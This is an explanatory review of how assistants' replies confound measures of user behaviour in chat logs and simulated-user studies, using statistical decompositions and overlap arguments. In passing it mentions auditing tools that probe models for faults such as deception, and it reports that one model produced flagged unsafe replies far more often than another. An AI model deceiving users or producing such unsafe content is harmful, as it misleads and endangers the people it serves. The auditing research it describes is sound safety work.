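# How the assistant's replies shape user behaviour, and how this confounds comparisons between assistants

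## Conversation logs, simulated users and the problem of the second speaker

Researchers who study how people use AI assistants mostly measure what users do, such as how long their messages are, how often they complain and when they give up. They take these measures from stored conversations and, increasingly, from simulated ones in which a language model plays the user. In both cases, what the user writes depends partly on what the assistant (the AI model together with its settings and interface) has just written. If two groups of users have talked to different assistants, a difference in their behaviour may therefore come from the assistants rather than the users.

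In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a programmer asked two versions of the same model for a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a Python toolkit for processing language. The ordinary version immediately wrote code that also converted the text to lower case and removed punctuation and common words, none of which the programmer had requested. The other version, trained to collaborate, first asked which splitting method the programmer preferred, how the function should handle errors and whether NLTK was installed. The programmer's next message would almost certainly differ between the two cases, because the first reply needs correcting and the second needs answers. A language model played the programmer, so the example illustrates how replies can shape user behaviour but is not evidence about people.

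*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 180 people, who each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or arranging a group dinner. Everyone sent the same prewritten requests. The assistant asked half of the participants two clarifying questions before answering, and answered the other half straight away. The answers were about the same length in both groups. Participants who were asked questions first accepted 60% of the answers without requesting changes, against 46% in the other group. They also spent less time reading, an average of 55 seconds against 81.

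The setting was somewhat artificial. Two of every three answers contained a planted error, and participants wrote their change requests into a form that no assistant answered. The answers that followed questions also matched the preferences people had just stated, while the other group got options picked at random, so some of the extra acceptance probably reflects a better fit. But both the questions and the better fit came from the assistant. Someone who saw only the messages might well have thought that the people who were asked questions were easy-going and the others fussy.

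### Logs and where they come from

A log is a stored record of a conversation between a user and an assistant. At a minimum, it contains the messages in order, and therefore each message's history, meaning everything said up to that point. Most logs also include a few labels. Logs do not normally show how long a user read or whether they checked a source. Zheng and colleagues could measure both only because they had built their own interface.

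The companies that run the big assistants have the best logs but usually cannot share them, because the conversations are private. Much published work therefore relies on two public collections.

Wenting Zhao and colleagues built the first of these, described in *WildChat* (2024), by giving free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to let them collect the transcripts anonymously. The service ran on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host small applications. The original release holds one million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, from April 2023 to May 2024. Each record includes the user's rough location and a scrambled form of their network address, which lets researchers link conversations that probably came from the same person.

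A later version, WildChat-4.8M, includes conversations up to 31 July 2025. Its public part has only 3.2 million conversations because the publishers left out toxic ones. The public conversations came from about 1.8 million users, according to *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025). Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that the replies in the newer conversations came mainly from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. WildChat users in 2023 and 2025 were therefore talking to different assistants.

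WildChat users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot ones. Much of the later WildChat data consists of near-identical, templated prompts for jobs like translation, which appear to come from programs rather than people chatting. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis. Any measure of message length in that period would partly reflect these automated prompts.

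For the second collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered one million conversations with 25 models on their own free website between April and August 2023. Visitors could talk to a single model, compare two anonymous models that the site picked at random, or compare two of their own choosing. The conversations are spread very unevenly across the models. Vicuna, an open model, was the site's default, and its 13-billion-parameter version accounts for 490,712 conversations, while GPT-4 accounts for 7,304. Each record names the model and gives the detected language and the output of an automatic filter for unsafe content. The records contain less information about the user than WildChat's, as Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno point out in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). Many visitors had come to try the models out, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs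 and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the whole collection as a set of evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models.

### What researchers count

The simplest measures are the number of turns and the number of words, and even these depend heavily on which conversations a study keeps. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2.54 turns per conversation for WildChat. The human baseline in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), also from WildChat, is 4.31. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports about seven, after selecting conversations from both public collections in which the user took at least four turns over a single task.

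Liu and colleagues measure tone with a classifier that labels each sentence the user writes as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. They measure wording by its readability and variety of vocabulary. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) examines whether users become more likely to use a kind of word when the assistant has just used it. Linguists call this tendency to move towards the other party's language accommodation.

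Corrections are harder to count, because someone has to decide what a correction is. *PersonaForge* (2026) uses a list of expressions, among them "wrong", "doesn't work", "you missed" and "not what I meant", and counts a session as corrected if any message after the first contains one. This method takes little work and is easy to repeat. But the list also includes "fix" and "error", which a programmer may use repeatedly without correcting the assistant.

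The alternative is to have a language model read the messages. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort every user message in WildChat that followed an opening request:

| Type of user message | Share of all user messages |
| --- | --- |
| Opening request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.51% |
| The same request repeated, without feedback | 4.77% |
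| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

Objections need finer categories, because a user who says "that's wrong" may be making a justified complaint or may be mistaken. To separate these cases, *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) uses language models to label the user's stance and reaction.

The table also shows why acceptance is hard to see in a log. People almost never write that they are satisfied. They usually stop without comment, as Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) note in *Flipping the Dialogue*, so a user who got what they wanted looks the same in the log as one who gave up. Some researchers try to judge from the text whether the user's task got done, but when Hicke and Tomlinson had two people label a sample this way, the two labellers agreed on only 62% of it. Zheng and colleagues asked their participants directly, which nobody can do with an old log.

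### Simulated users

A user simulator is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation. Wu and colleagues define it as a function that takes the conversation history and returns a probability for each message the user might send next. The simulator draws one message, the assistant replies, both messages join the history, and the cycle repeats until the simulator ends the conversation or reaches a limit.

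Most researchers build a simulated user by prompting an ordinary assistant model to play a human with a given goal. The simplest simulator that Suh and colleagues tested works this way, with added advice such as not to be too detailed. Their more elaborate versions open the conversation with a real person's first message and give the model a persona for the rest, such as an impatient user who expects quick answers. The weakness of prompting is that these models tend to be more cooperative and better organised than real users, because developers have trained them to be helpful and orderly.

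The other method is to train a model on what people wrote. Naous and colleagues took 384,336 English conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarise in general terms what each user wanted. They then trained models to produce the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. Each user message provides one training example, and each conversation provides one more, in which the model has to produce a special end marker after the last reply. The model learns from these final examples when people leave.

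Simulators have three main uses, and the first is testing. τ-Bench, which Liu and colleagues use as an example, tests whether an assistant follows a company's rules when a language model plays an airline or retail customer. The choice of simulator can change the score considerably. Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o's success rate on coding and mathematics problems was 74.6% with a prompted simulator but 57.4% with their trained one.

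Developers also use simulators to train assistants. Wu and colleagues had a simulator play out the next few exchanges after a candidate reply, and rewarded the reply for how well the whole conversation went rather than how good the reply looked on its own. The choice of simulator also affects the resulting assistant. Suh and colleagues trained copies of one assistant against different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained against a prompted simulator did no better than the untrained original, winning 51% of comparisons, while the copy trained against a simulator that had learned from WildChat won 58%.

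The third use is auditing, the search for misbehaviour before a model's release. Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, generates artificial conversations in which a language model plays the user and tries to draw out serious faults such as deception. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI used real conversations instead of a simulator. They had newer models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 WildChat conversations, and graded the replies for 19 kinds of fault. The users in those conversations, however, had been writing to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 rather than to the newer models.

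### The assistant as a confounder

Suppose a coach compares the five-kilometre times of two running clubs to find out which has the fitter members, but one club ran on a flat track and the other ran up a hill. The hill slows anyone who runs on it, so the times reflect both the runners' fitness and the slope. The slope is a confounder, meaning a factor that influences the outcome and also differs between the groups, so that its effect looks like a difference between the groups themselves. Both conditions are necessary. If both clubs had run up the same hill, it would have slowed everyone, but the comparison would have been much fairer.

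In studies of users, the assistant is a confounder because it influences how users behave and often differs between the groups that researchers compare.

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Vicuna-33B and Llama-2-13B-chat each have about 30,000 conversations. The automatic filter flagged something the user wrote in 7,083 of the Vicuna conversations (23%) and 831 of the Llama ones (under 3%). It also flagged Vicuna's replies in 6,721 conversations and Llama's in 53. Vicuna may have attracted more users who wanted forbidden text, but its replies also gave those users a reason to continue and come back, while repeated refusals give users a reason to stop. Duplicate prompts may also have inflated the numbers. These counts alone are not enough to determine how much of the difference was due to the users each model attracted.

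Comparisons of real and simulated users are confounded in the same way. In Liu and colleagues' study, the real users had talked to the various models in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, while the simulated users all talked to GPT-4o-mini. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, and a simulator with a plain "human user" persona, itself running on GPT-4o-mini, wrote 418. The choice of simulator clearly affects length, since averages ranged from 90 to 2,102 words across simulators talking to that one assistant. But the gap between 150 and 418 words could come from the change of user, the change of assistant or both, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

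## How the assistant enters every measure of user behaviour

The averages of 150 and 418 words each come from exchanges between users and an assistant. Writing out the probability of such an exchange shows how the assistant affects such averages and lets us split a gap between two of them into a part due to the users and a part due to the assistants.

### A conversation as a product of two rules

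Call the user's messages u₁, u₂ and so on, and the assistant's replies x₁, x₂ and so on. A user's response rule is the set of probabilities with which the user writes each possible next message, given the history. The assistant has a rule of the same kind for its replies. When real users R talk to assistant A, the probability of a particular conversation is

R(u₁) × A(x₁ | u₁) × R(u₂ | u₁, x₁) × A(x₂ | u₁, x₁, u₂) × …

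where the bar means "given". *Controllable User Simulation* starts from this factorisation. Replacing A with another assistant, B, changes every second term and leaves the user's terms alone. If B happens to refuse a request in exactly the words A would have used, the user is as likely to rephrase it in either case.

Averages mix the two rules. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of user messages contain an objection. That share is

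M(R,A) = the sum, over all histories, of (share of user messages that follow this history) × (probability that R objects after it)

The second factor depends only on the user, but the first also depends on the assistant, which wrote half of every history. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this step by step for models that use tools. The probability of reaching a longer history is the probability of the shorter one, multiplied by the probability of the model's next action and the probability of the response it gets. A single different reply therefore changes the chances of everything that follows. Liao and colleagues were training small models on the recorded work of larger ones, and a small model's early mistakes can lead it into situations missing from the recordings.

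The assistant also affects how many messages each person contributes. If B irritates impatient people and they leave after one reply, most of the later messages in B's logs will come from patient people. An average over all messages will therefore make B's users look calmer than they were at the start.

*Controllable User Simulation* includes conversations between real people shopping for footwear and assistants with different manners. Shoppers refined their requests step by step 31.7% of the time with a wordy "domain expert" and 41.3% of the time with a very terse "matchmaker". Their messages were about the same length, at 12.0 and 11.7 words. If the two groups of shoppers were alike to begin with, the assistant's manner affected what they did much more than how much they wrote.

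The factorisation assumes that the history contains everything the user reacts to. But a stored transcript usually omits how long the reply took, how the page looked and whether the user knew which company's model was answering. *Controllable User Simulation* proves that if the user has an unrecorded state, such as dwindling patience, the probability of the next message given the history is still the same under both assistants, because the assistant's terms appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. The proof applies only when the assistant's replies depend on nothing but the conversation. If an assistant also uses a stored profile of the user, its replies depend on information missing from the transcript, and the terms no longer cancel.

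### Splitting the raw gap

Let S stand for simulated users, and suppose that a researcher has logs of real users with A and has run a simulator with B. The researcher can calculate the raw gap, M(S,B) − M(R,A). Adding and subtracting M(R,B), the average for real users with B, gives

M(S,B) − M(R,A) = [M(S,B) − M(R,B)] + [M(R,B) − M(R,A)]

The first bracket is the simulator gap, the difference in behaviour between simulated and real users who talk to the same assistant. The second is the assistant effect, the change in real users' behaviour when only the assistant changes. Both brackets contain M(R,B), which nobody has measured, so the raw gap is compatible with a simulator gap of any size, as long as the assistant effect makes up the difference.

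An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that every reply either agrees or disagrees with the user, and that users object after 20% of disagreements and 8% of agreements. (The rates are close to those that *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* found in WildChat.) Assistant A disagrees in 5% of its replies and B in 30%. The same users then object at these rates:

- With A: 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 8% = 8.6%
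- With B: 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 8% = 11.6%

The assistant effect is 3 percentage points, because B disagrees 25 points more often and a disagreement raises the chance of an objection by 12 points (0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03). The effect would be zero if the assistants disagreed equally often, or if disagreement didn't make users more likely to object.

A perfect simulator objects after exactly 20% of disagreements and 8% of agreements. When it is run with B, it objects to 11.6% of replies. The researcher compares this with the 8.6% in A's logs and wrongly concludes that the simulator is too argumentative. A second simulator objects to 8.6% of replies, regardless of what the assistant says. It matches the logs exactly, but real users of B would object 3 percentage points more often. The table also includes a third simulator, which objects to 10% of replies whichever assistant it is run with.

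| Simulator | Rate with A | Rate with B | Raw gap (simulator with B minus real users with A) | Simulator gap with B | Simulator gap with A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 8.6% | 11.6% | +3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 8.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Always 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | +1.4 | −1.6 | +1.4 |

A researcher who picks the simulator with the smallest raw gap will choose the second and reject the perfect one.

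Simulators can get the level of behaviour right and its response to change wrong, as Li and Ji (2026) found in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They had three language models imitate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 messages about climate change. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale against 23 to 24. But their estimates of how much each message changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the correlation between errors in predicted answers and errors in estimated effects was only 0.10. When Li and Ji chose a prompt by how well it reproduced individual answers, the estimated effects got worse in eight of nine cases. The three models are old and the treatment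 was a message rather than an assistant, but matching the logs of one assistant is likewise weak evidence that a simulator will react correctly to another.

### The other ordering and the interaction

The researcher could have added and subtracted M(S,A) instead:

M(S,B) − M(R,A) = [M(S,A) − M(R,A)] + [M(S,B) − M(S,A)]

This ordering measures the simulator gap with A and the assistant effect on simulated users. For the simulator that objects 10% of the time with either assistant, it gives a gap of +1.4 and an effect of zero, whereas the first ordering gave −1.6 and +3.0. The simulator therefore objects too much by this calculation and too little by the first, and both are correct because real users object less than 10% of the time with A and more than 10% with B.

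The difference between the two simulator gaps is the interaction:

interaction = [M(S,B) − M(R,B)] − [M(S,A) − M(R,A)]

The interaction measures how far the assistant effect on simulated users differs from the effect on real users. It is zero for the perfect simulator, and the two orderings agree. It is −3.0 points for both constant simulators. The raw gap is the sum of the simulator gap with A, the assistant effect on real users, and the interaction.

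Demographers have had the same problem since at least 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two groups' death rates into two parts. One part comes from the groups' composition, such as their ages, and the other from the death rates at each age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) describe two versions of her method in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*. One version has a separate interaction term, and the other evaluates each part at the average of the two groups, which in effect divides the interaction equally between the two parts. In the invented example, the mix of agreeing and disagreeing replies corresponds to the age distribution, and the objection rates after each kind of reply correspond to the death rates.

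Dividing the interaction equally can hide a fault. The simulator that always objects at 10% is wrong with both assistants, but −1.6 and +1.4 average to −0.1, so it looks almost perfect. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) object to averaging for this reason in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*. They split the gap between men's and women's death rates in 139 subsets of intensive-care data, once with men as the reference group and once with women. Switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a large pretrained model. Most of these reversals were not statistically significant, but enough were that the paper recommends always reporting both directions.

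*Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) uses the example of instant coffee to argue for a separate interaction term. Neither the powder nor the water makes coffee alone, but a two-part split has to credit the pleasure of drinking it to whichever was added last.

Quintero and colleagues see no general reason to prefer one reference group, but with simulators there often is one. Someone who wants to use a simulator to test B needs to know the simulator gap with B, which requires some real conversations with B. The gap with A is easier to measure, because the logs exist and the researcher only has to run the simulator with A (if A is still available). But it can stand in for the gap with B only if the interaction is small.

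*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an assistant's style of reply can affect a simulated user's behaviour. The simulated users had to book hotels, trains and taxis by working through lists of options in a fixed order, and the score was the share of 500 tasks that a simulator carried out exactly as instructed. The assistant used the same model throughout, but its style of reply varied. With an ordinary prompt, the simulator scored 62.8% when the assistant only named the task and reported success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant also repeated the details of the attempt. In one failed case, the simulator gave up on taxis after trying three of the five car models on its list. When the assistant repeated the name of each model, the replies served as the simulator's memory, and it went on to the fourth model and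 booked the taxi.

Teja and colleagues then prompted the simulator to keep a written record of what it had tried. It scored 96.0% with the terse assistant and 94.2% with the more informative one. Switching from the terse assistant to the informative one therefore raised the score by 30 points under the old prompt and lowered it by 1.8 under the new one. A researcher who tested the old prompt with the informative assistant and the new prompt with the terse one would measure a gain of 3.2 points from the new prompt. With the terse assistant in both tests, the gain is 33.2. These scores measure how well the simulator follows instructions, not how closely it resembles people, but the same arithmetic applies to measures of resemblance.

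Interactions can also arise because the assistant's replies change who the model is simulating. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language, the model may respond as a serious athlete would. If the coach speaks in general terms, it may respond as a less active man would. A real man's past would be the same with either coach. Lin and colleagues tested for this problem by having simulated users discuss a book or film with an assistant that either praised or criticised it, then asking them about things the assistant could not have changed, such as their race and citizenship. For most of the models, the answers differed between the two conditions. When this happens, the effect on simulated users, M(S,B) − M(S,A), partly reflects a change in who is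 being simulated.

### Confounder, treatment and mediator

A causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to each thing it affects, helps a researcher decide what to hold constant. Arrows run from a user's lasting traits to every message the user writes, and from the choice of assistant to every reply. Arrows also run from each message and each reply to all later messages and replies. A measure of user behaviour uses only the user's messages, but the choice of assistant still affects it through the replies.

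Comparing real logs with simulations adds another cause, the source of the data, which determines both the kind of user (real or simulated) and the assistant. This creates a second route between the kind of user and the behaviour, which runs back to the data source, on to the assistant, and then through its replies to the user's later messages. Statisticians call this a backdoor path, and it makes the assistant a confounder here. Running the simulator with the same assistant as in the logs closes this path.

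A study of how B affects people has to vary the assistant, because the assistant is the treatment. The confounders are now the users' traits, since people choose their assistants. Programmers, for example, may prefer A and also write in a particular way whichever assistant they use. Random assignment breaks the link between traits and assistant, as in the experiment that gave clarifying questions to half of 180 people. It offers less protection with simulated users. Lin and colleagues point out that the model simulating a user infers unstated traits after it receives the assistant's words, so two users with identical descriptions may still end up with different traits.

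The replies can also be a mediator, a step on the way from a cause to its effect. In the invented example, suppose that B disagrees with 40% of vague requests and 20% of detailed ones. Half of the real users open with a vague request, so B disagrees with them 30% of the time, as before. A simulator always opens with a detailed request, but then objects as often as real users do, 20% of the time after a disagreement and 8% after an agreement. B disagrees with the simulator only 20% of the time, so the simulator objects in 10.4% of cases, compared with 11.6% for real users. There is no confounding, because the assistant is the same for both. The simulator's opening messages cause the whole 1.2-point gap by changing how often B disagrees.

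Whether to count those 1.2 points depends on the purpose. Someone using the simulator to predict how often B's users will object should count them, because the prediction will be wrong by that much. Someone trying to repair the simulator needs to know that the error comes from its opening requests rather than its reactions. They can check this by comparing real and simulated messages written from identical histories, as *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) does with sales conversations. Kitagawa's arithmetic can't be used to choose between these purposes, because it doesn't assume any causal order. *Decomposing mental health inequities* contrasts it on this point with mediation analysis, which places the mediator on the path between cause and outcome.

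### Why the first message is only partly safe

The first term of the product, R(u₁), contains no reply, so the assistant cannot have influenced the opening message within a single conversation. Researchers who compare only opening messages therefore avoid most of the difficulty. The assistant's replies also cannot affect traits fixed before the conversation, such as age or the purpose of the visit, so *Controllable User Simulation* recommends describing simulated users by such traits. A label like "easily frustrated" is unreliable if it was assigned after reading the whole conversation, because a bad assistant may have caused the frustration.

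Text the interface shows beforehand, such as example prompts or a hint in the text box, can shape even the user's opening message. This text counts as part of the assistant.

Earlier conversations matter more, because most users have talked to the assistant before and have learned what it can do and how much detail it needs. An analysis can account for this by treating all of a person's conversations with a product as one long conversation. The first message of the tenth conversation then has the replies from the previous nine in its history, so its probability depends on the assistant just as that of any later message does. Only the first message of the first conversation has an empty history, and even then the user may have picked up habits from a rival product.

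People who dislike an assistant stop opening conversations with it, so the opening messages in an older assistant's logs come disproportionately from people it suited. If a simulator takes real opening messages from assistant A's logs and continues the conversations with assistant B, the results are still influenced by A, because A affected which users wrote those messages.

### Overlap and what logs cannot supply

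M(R,B) is usually the missing number, and one might try to estimate it from A's logs by giving more weight to the histories that are more common with B. In the invented example, disagreements make up 5% of A's replies and 30% of B's, so each user message that follows a disagreement should count six times (0.30 ÷ 0.05) and each message that follows an agreement 0.74 times (0.70 ÷ 0.95). The reweighted objection rate is 11.6%, which is correct for B and is obtained without any real user talking to B.

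This works only if every history that can occur with B can also occur with A, a condition called overlap. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) states the same condition for AI agents that take actions: every combination of situation and action that the new agent might reach must have had a chance of appearing in the old records.

Suppose that A never disagrees, and that in its logs users object after 8% of agreements. Since 70% of B's replies agree, those replies contribute 5.6 points to the rate for B. The other 30% disagree, and A's logs contain no data on how users respond to disagreement. Users might object to all of these replies or none, so M(R,B) could be anywhere from 5.6% to 35.6%. More conversations with A would not narrow this range. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) proves more generally that where overlap fails, there are studies whose data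 cannot determine the effect unless the researcher adds assumptions about how the outcomes are distributed. Here, the researcher might assume that users respond to a disagreement as they do to some other kind of reply that A gives.

Thin overlap is a milder form of the same problem. Only about 50 of a thousand messages from A's logs follow a disagreement, and the estimate for B depends heavily on them. After reweighting, the thousand messages are about as informative as 430 equally weighted ones.

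The weights multiply over a conversation. Five disagreements in a row are 7,776 times (six to the fifth power) as likely with B as with A, and with A they occur about three times in ten million. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time*, describe the same exponential decline for sequences of medical treatments. Their method gives most weight to patients who had a reasonable chance of receiving either sequence. This makes the estimates steadier, but the estimates then mainly describe those patients. For assistants, they would mainly describe the conversations that A and B might both have had.

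Real replies are also far more varied than "agree" and "disagree". A language model gives nearly any text some tiny probability, so overlap often holds in theory. In practice, A will never write the exact 300 words that B wrote, so a researcher has to describe replies by a few features, such as length, tone and whether they refuse. Each added feature makes it more believable that the description captures what users react to, but also makes it easier to tell which assistant wrote the reply. Overlap fails once the features identify the assistant with certainty. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this tension for observational studies in general. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that if overlap is to hold with a fixed safety margin as the number of features grows, the two groups must be nearly identical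 on the average feature. Two assistants with different habits of length, layout and tone are unlikely to meet that standard.

One response is to attempt a more limited estimate. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reduces each of the coach's turns to two choices, which tool to use and which style to write in. It evaluates those choices one turn at a time, caps every weight at 50, and does not claim to give an unbiased estimate of what a different coach would achieve over a whole conversation.

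## How users change their wording and their requests

An assistant can change what people write in at least two ways. Through accommodation, people adjust to the assistant's wording within a conversation, mostly without noticing, which mainly affects the words they choose. People also learn what a model can do and write their requests accordingly. This is called prompt adaptation, and it mainly affects how much they write and how much they spell out.

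### Taking over the assistant's words

Susan Brennan reported in 1996 that people adopted the terms a computer used. Later experiments showed that this depends partly on what people believe about the system. In 2006 Pearson and colleagues told people they were working with either a basic or an advanced program. The programs behaved identically, but people copied more words when they believed the program was basic. Branigan and colleagues found the same in 2011, and also found that people copied more when they believed their partner was a computer rather than a person. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) describes a similar result for sentence structure and gives the usual explanation, that people adapt more to a partner they think has limited abilities.

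If that explanation is right, people should accommodate a fluent modern assistant less. Blevins measured how much people accommodate ChatGPT, using WildChat conversations of two to ten exchanges in English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. The sample has 5,000 conversations in each of five languages and between 2,482 and 4,811 in each of the other three.

For a given word or class of words, a user's score is

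score = P(the user's message contains it, given that the reply just before contained it) − P(the user's message contains it)

If users write "function" in 4% of all their messages but in 18% of those that follow a reply containing "function", the score for that word is 0.14. The model's score is calculated the same way, by comparing each reply to the user message before it. For nouns, Blevins averaged the scores of the 100 most frequent in each language, where possible using only nouns with synonyms, so that the writer had a choice. For function words (grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and negations), the average covers up to nine classes.

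To see how people treat each other, Blevins also scored English conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues, and from a technical support channel for the Ubuntu operating system.

| Who is responding (English) | Nouns | Function words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, to its users | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| People in DailyDialog | 0.132 | 0.036 |
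| People asking for help with Ubuntu | 0.104 | 0.022 |
| People giving help with Ubuntu | 0.103 | 0.020 |

Blevins concludes that people accommodate ChatGPT about as much as they accommodate each other, while ChatGPT accommodates them far more. This gap appeared in all eight languages. Users' noun scores ranged from 0.107 to 0.144 and ChatGPT's from 0.360 to 0.590. Negation was an exception to the similarity with human conversation, as users scored 0.081 with ChatGPT but scores in both human collections were close to zero. Scores did not consistently rise or fall over the course of a conversation.

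### From a score to an assistant effect

The score compares messages that follow a reply containing the word with all messages, which include those same ones. To predict what a change of assistant would do, we need the difference between the user's rate after a reply with the word (call it p₁) and after a reply without it (p₀). If a share q of replies contain the word, the user's overall rate is q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀. Subtracting this from p₁ gives

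score = (1 − q) × (p₁ − p₀), so p₁ − p₀ = score ÷ (1 − q)

For a word that appears in 10% of assistant A's replies, the average noun score of 0.141 means that users are about 16 percentage points more likely to write the word after a reply that contains it than after one that doesn't (0.141 / 0.9 = 0.157). If assistant B uses the word in 50% of its replies, users react the same way, and the link is wholly causal, users' own use of the word should be about 6 points higher with B (0.4 × 0.157). Most words will differ much less than this between two assistants. A difference between 10% and 15% of replies predicts a rise of only 0.8 points.

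The same formula complicates the comparison with human conversation. Since p₁ − p₀ cannot exceed 1, the score cannot exceed 1 − q. Most kinds of function word appear in nearly every long reply, so q is close to 1 for them. Judging by the sizes of Blevins's collections, an exchange in the English WildChat sample averages about 430 tokens (roughly, words), against 28 in DailyDialog and 40 in the Ubuntu chats. Suppose that 90% of ChatGPT's replies contain an article but only 50% of turns in DailyDialog do. A score of 0.03 would mean that p₁ and p₀ differ by 30 percentage points for ChatGPT's users but by 6 for people talking to each other. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that people accommodate ChatGPT and other people equally.

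### Whether the link is causal

The predicted 6 points are an effect of the assistant only if seeing the word in a reply makes users write it. Shared topics can produce the same score even if replies have no influence on users' wording. Suppose 20% of conversations are about programming and nobody writes "function" in the others. In the programming conversations, the assistant uses the word in 55% of its replies and users write it in 18% of their messages, regardless of what the other has just written.

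Users then write "function" in 18% of messages that follow a reply containing it and in 3.6% of all messages, which gives a score of 0.144. The assistant uses it in 55% of replies to messages that contain it and in 11% of all replies, which gives 0.44. These scores almost exactly match Blevins's averages for English nouns, even though giving the assistant a different vocabulary would not change the users' wording in this example. The threefold gap between the scores comes entirely from the assistant using the word about three times as often as users do.

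Topic probably accounts for a good part of the real noun scores. Blevins's list of frequent English nouns includes "function", "code", "character" and "customer", words that belong to particular tasks. Function words depend less on topic but also depend on length. A long message is more likely than a short one to contain a negation or a pronoun, so if long messages tend to get long replies, the two will share function words for that reason alone.

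A user's wording can also match the assistant's because the assistant copied the user first. Suppose a user calls a program a "script", the reply uses the same word, and the user then uses it again. The user's second message matches the reply only because the reply matched the first message. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) tested for this copying in *Do language models accommodate their users?* They had 16 models, all versions of Gemma 3 or Llama 3, take over one speaker's turns in conversations from three existing collections. In 79% of the 48 combinations of model and collection, the model reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the original human speaker had.

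An analyst could reduce both problems by comparing conversations about the same task and counting only words that the assistant used before the user did. A stronger test is to control what the partner writes. Branigan and colleagues scripted the partner's words, so their participants' copying cannot have resulted from the partner copying them. But the participants were naming pictures, so we can't tell from this how large the effect is in ordinary chat.

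Two more recent experiments used real language models as partners. Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, had 20 people play a game in which two players each write a word at the same time, see both words, and try to arrive at the same word within 16 rounds. The partner was either a person or GPT-4o, and the label shown to the player was sometimes false. People chose words less closely related to their partner's last word when the partner was GPT-4o, regardless of the label. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o moved towards the player's words more than a person would, so players could stay close to their own words and wait for it to match them. If so, users may accommodate an assistant less when it accommodates them a lot. The label's lack of effect seems to conflict with the older findings about beliefs, but an experiment with 20 participants could easily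 have missed an effect.

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, randomly paired people with another person or with GPT-5, without telling them which. Partners took turns describing ambiguous shapes for the other to pick out of a grid. Pairs of people cut their descriptions from about 20 words to 6 over the game, while pairs of GPT-5 copies barely shortened theirs, from 58 words to 56. People paired with GPT-5 wrote longer messages than people paired with another person. Because the pairing was random, this is good evidence that the partner affects message length. However, 59 of the 168 people recruited did not finish, and frustration with one kind of partner may have influenced who stayed.

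In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to keep its descriptions short and use analogies. Descriptions in the mixed pairs became much shorter, about the same length as those in human pairs. The reported averages combine the person's messages with GPT-5's own, so they don't show how much the people changed.

### Pronouns over longer conversations

Blevins's sample includes no model newer than GPT-4, and its scores stayed roughly flat over a conversation. Chen and colleagues studied 1,319 English WildChat conversations with GPT-4o, each at least five exchanges long, and found one kind of accommodation that grows as the conversation goes on. They compared the mix of function words in each user message with the mix in the reply just before it and in a random reply from a different conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, users' messages were 0.037 more similar to the preceding reply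 than to the random one, and GPT-4o's replies were 0.068 more similar to their own user's messages.

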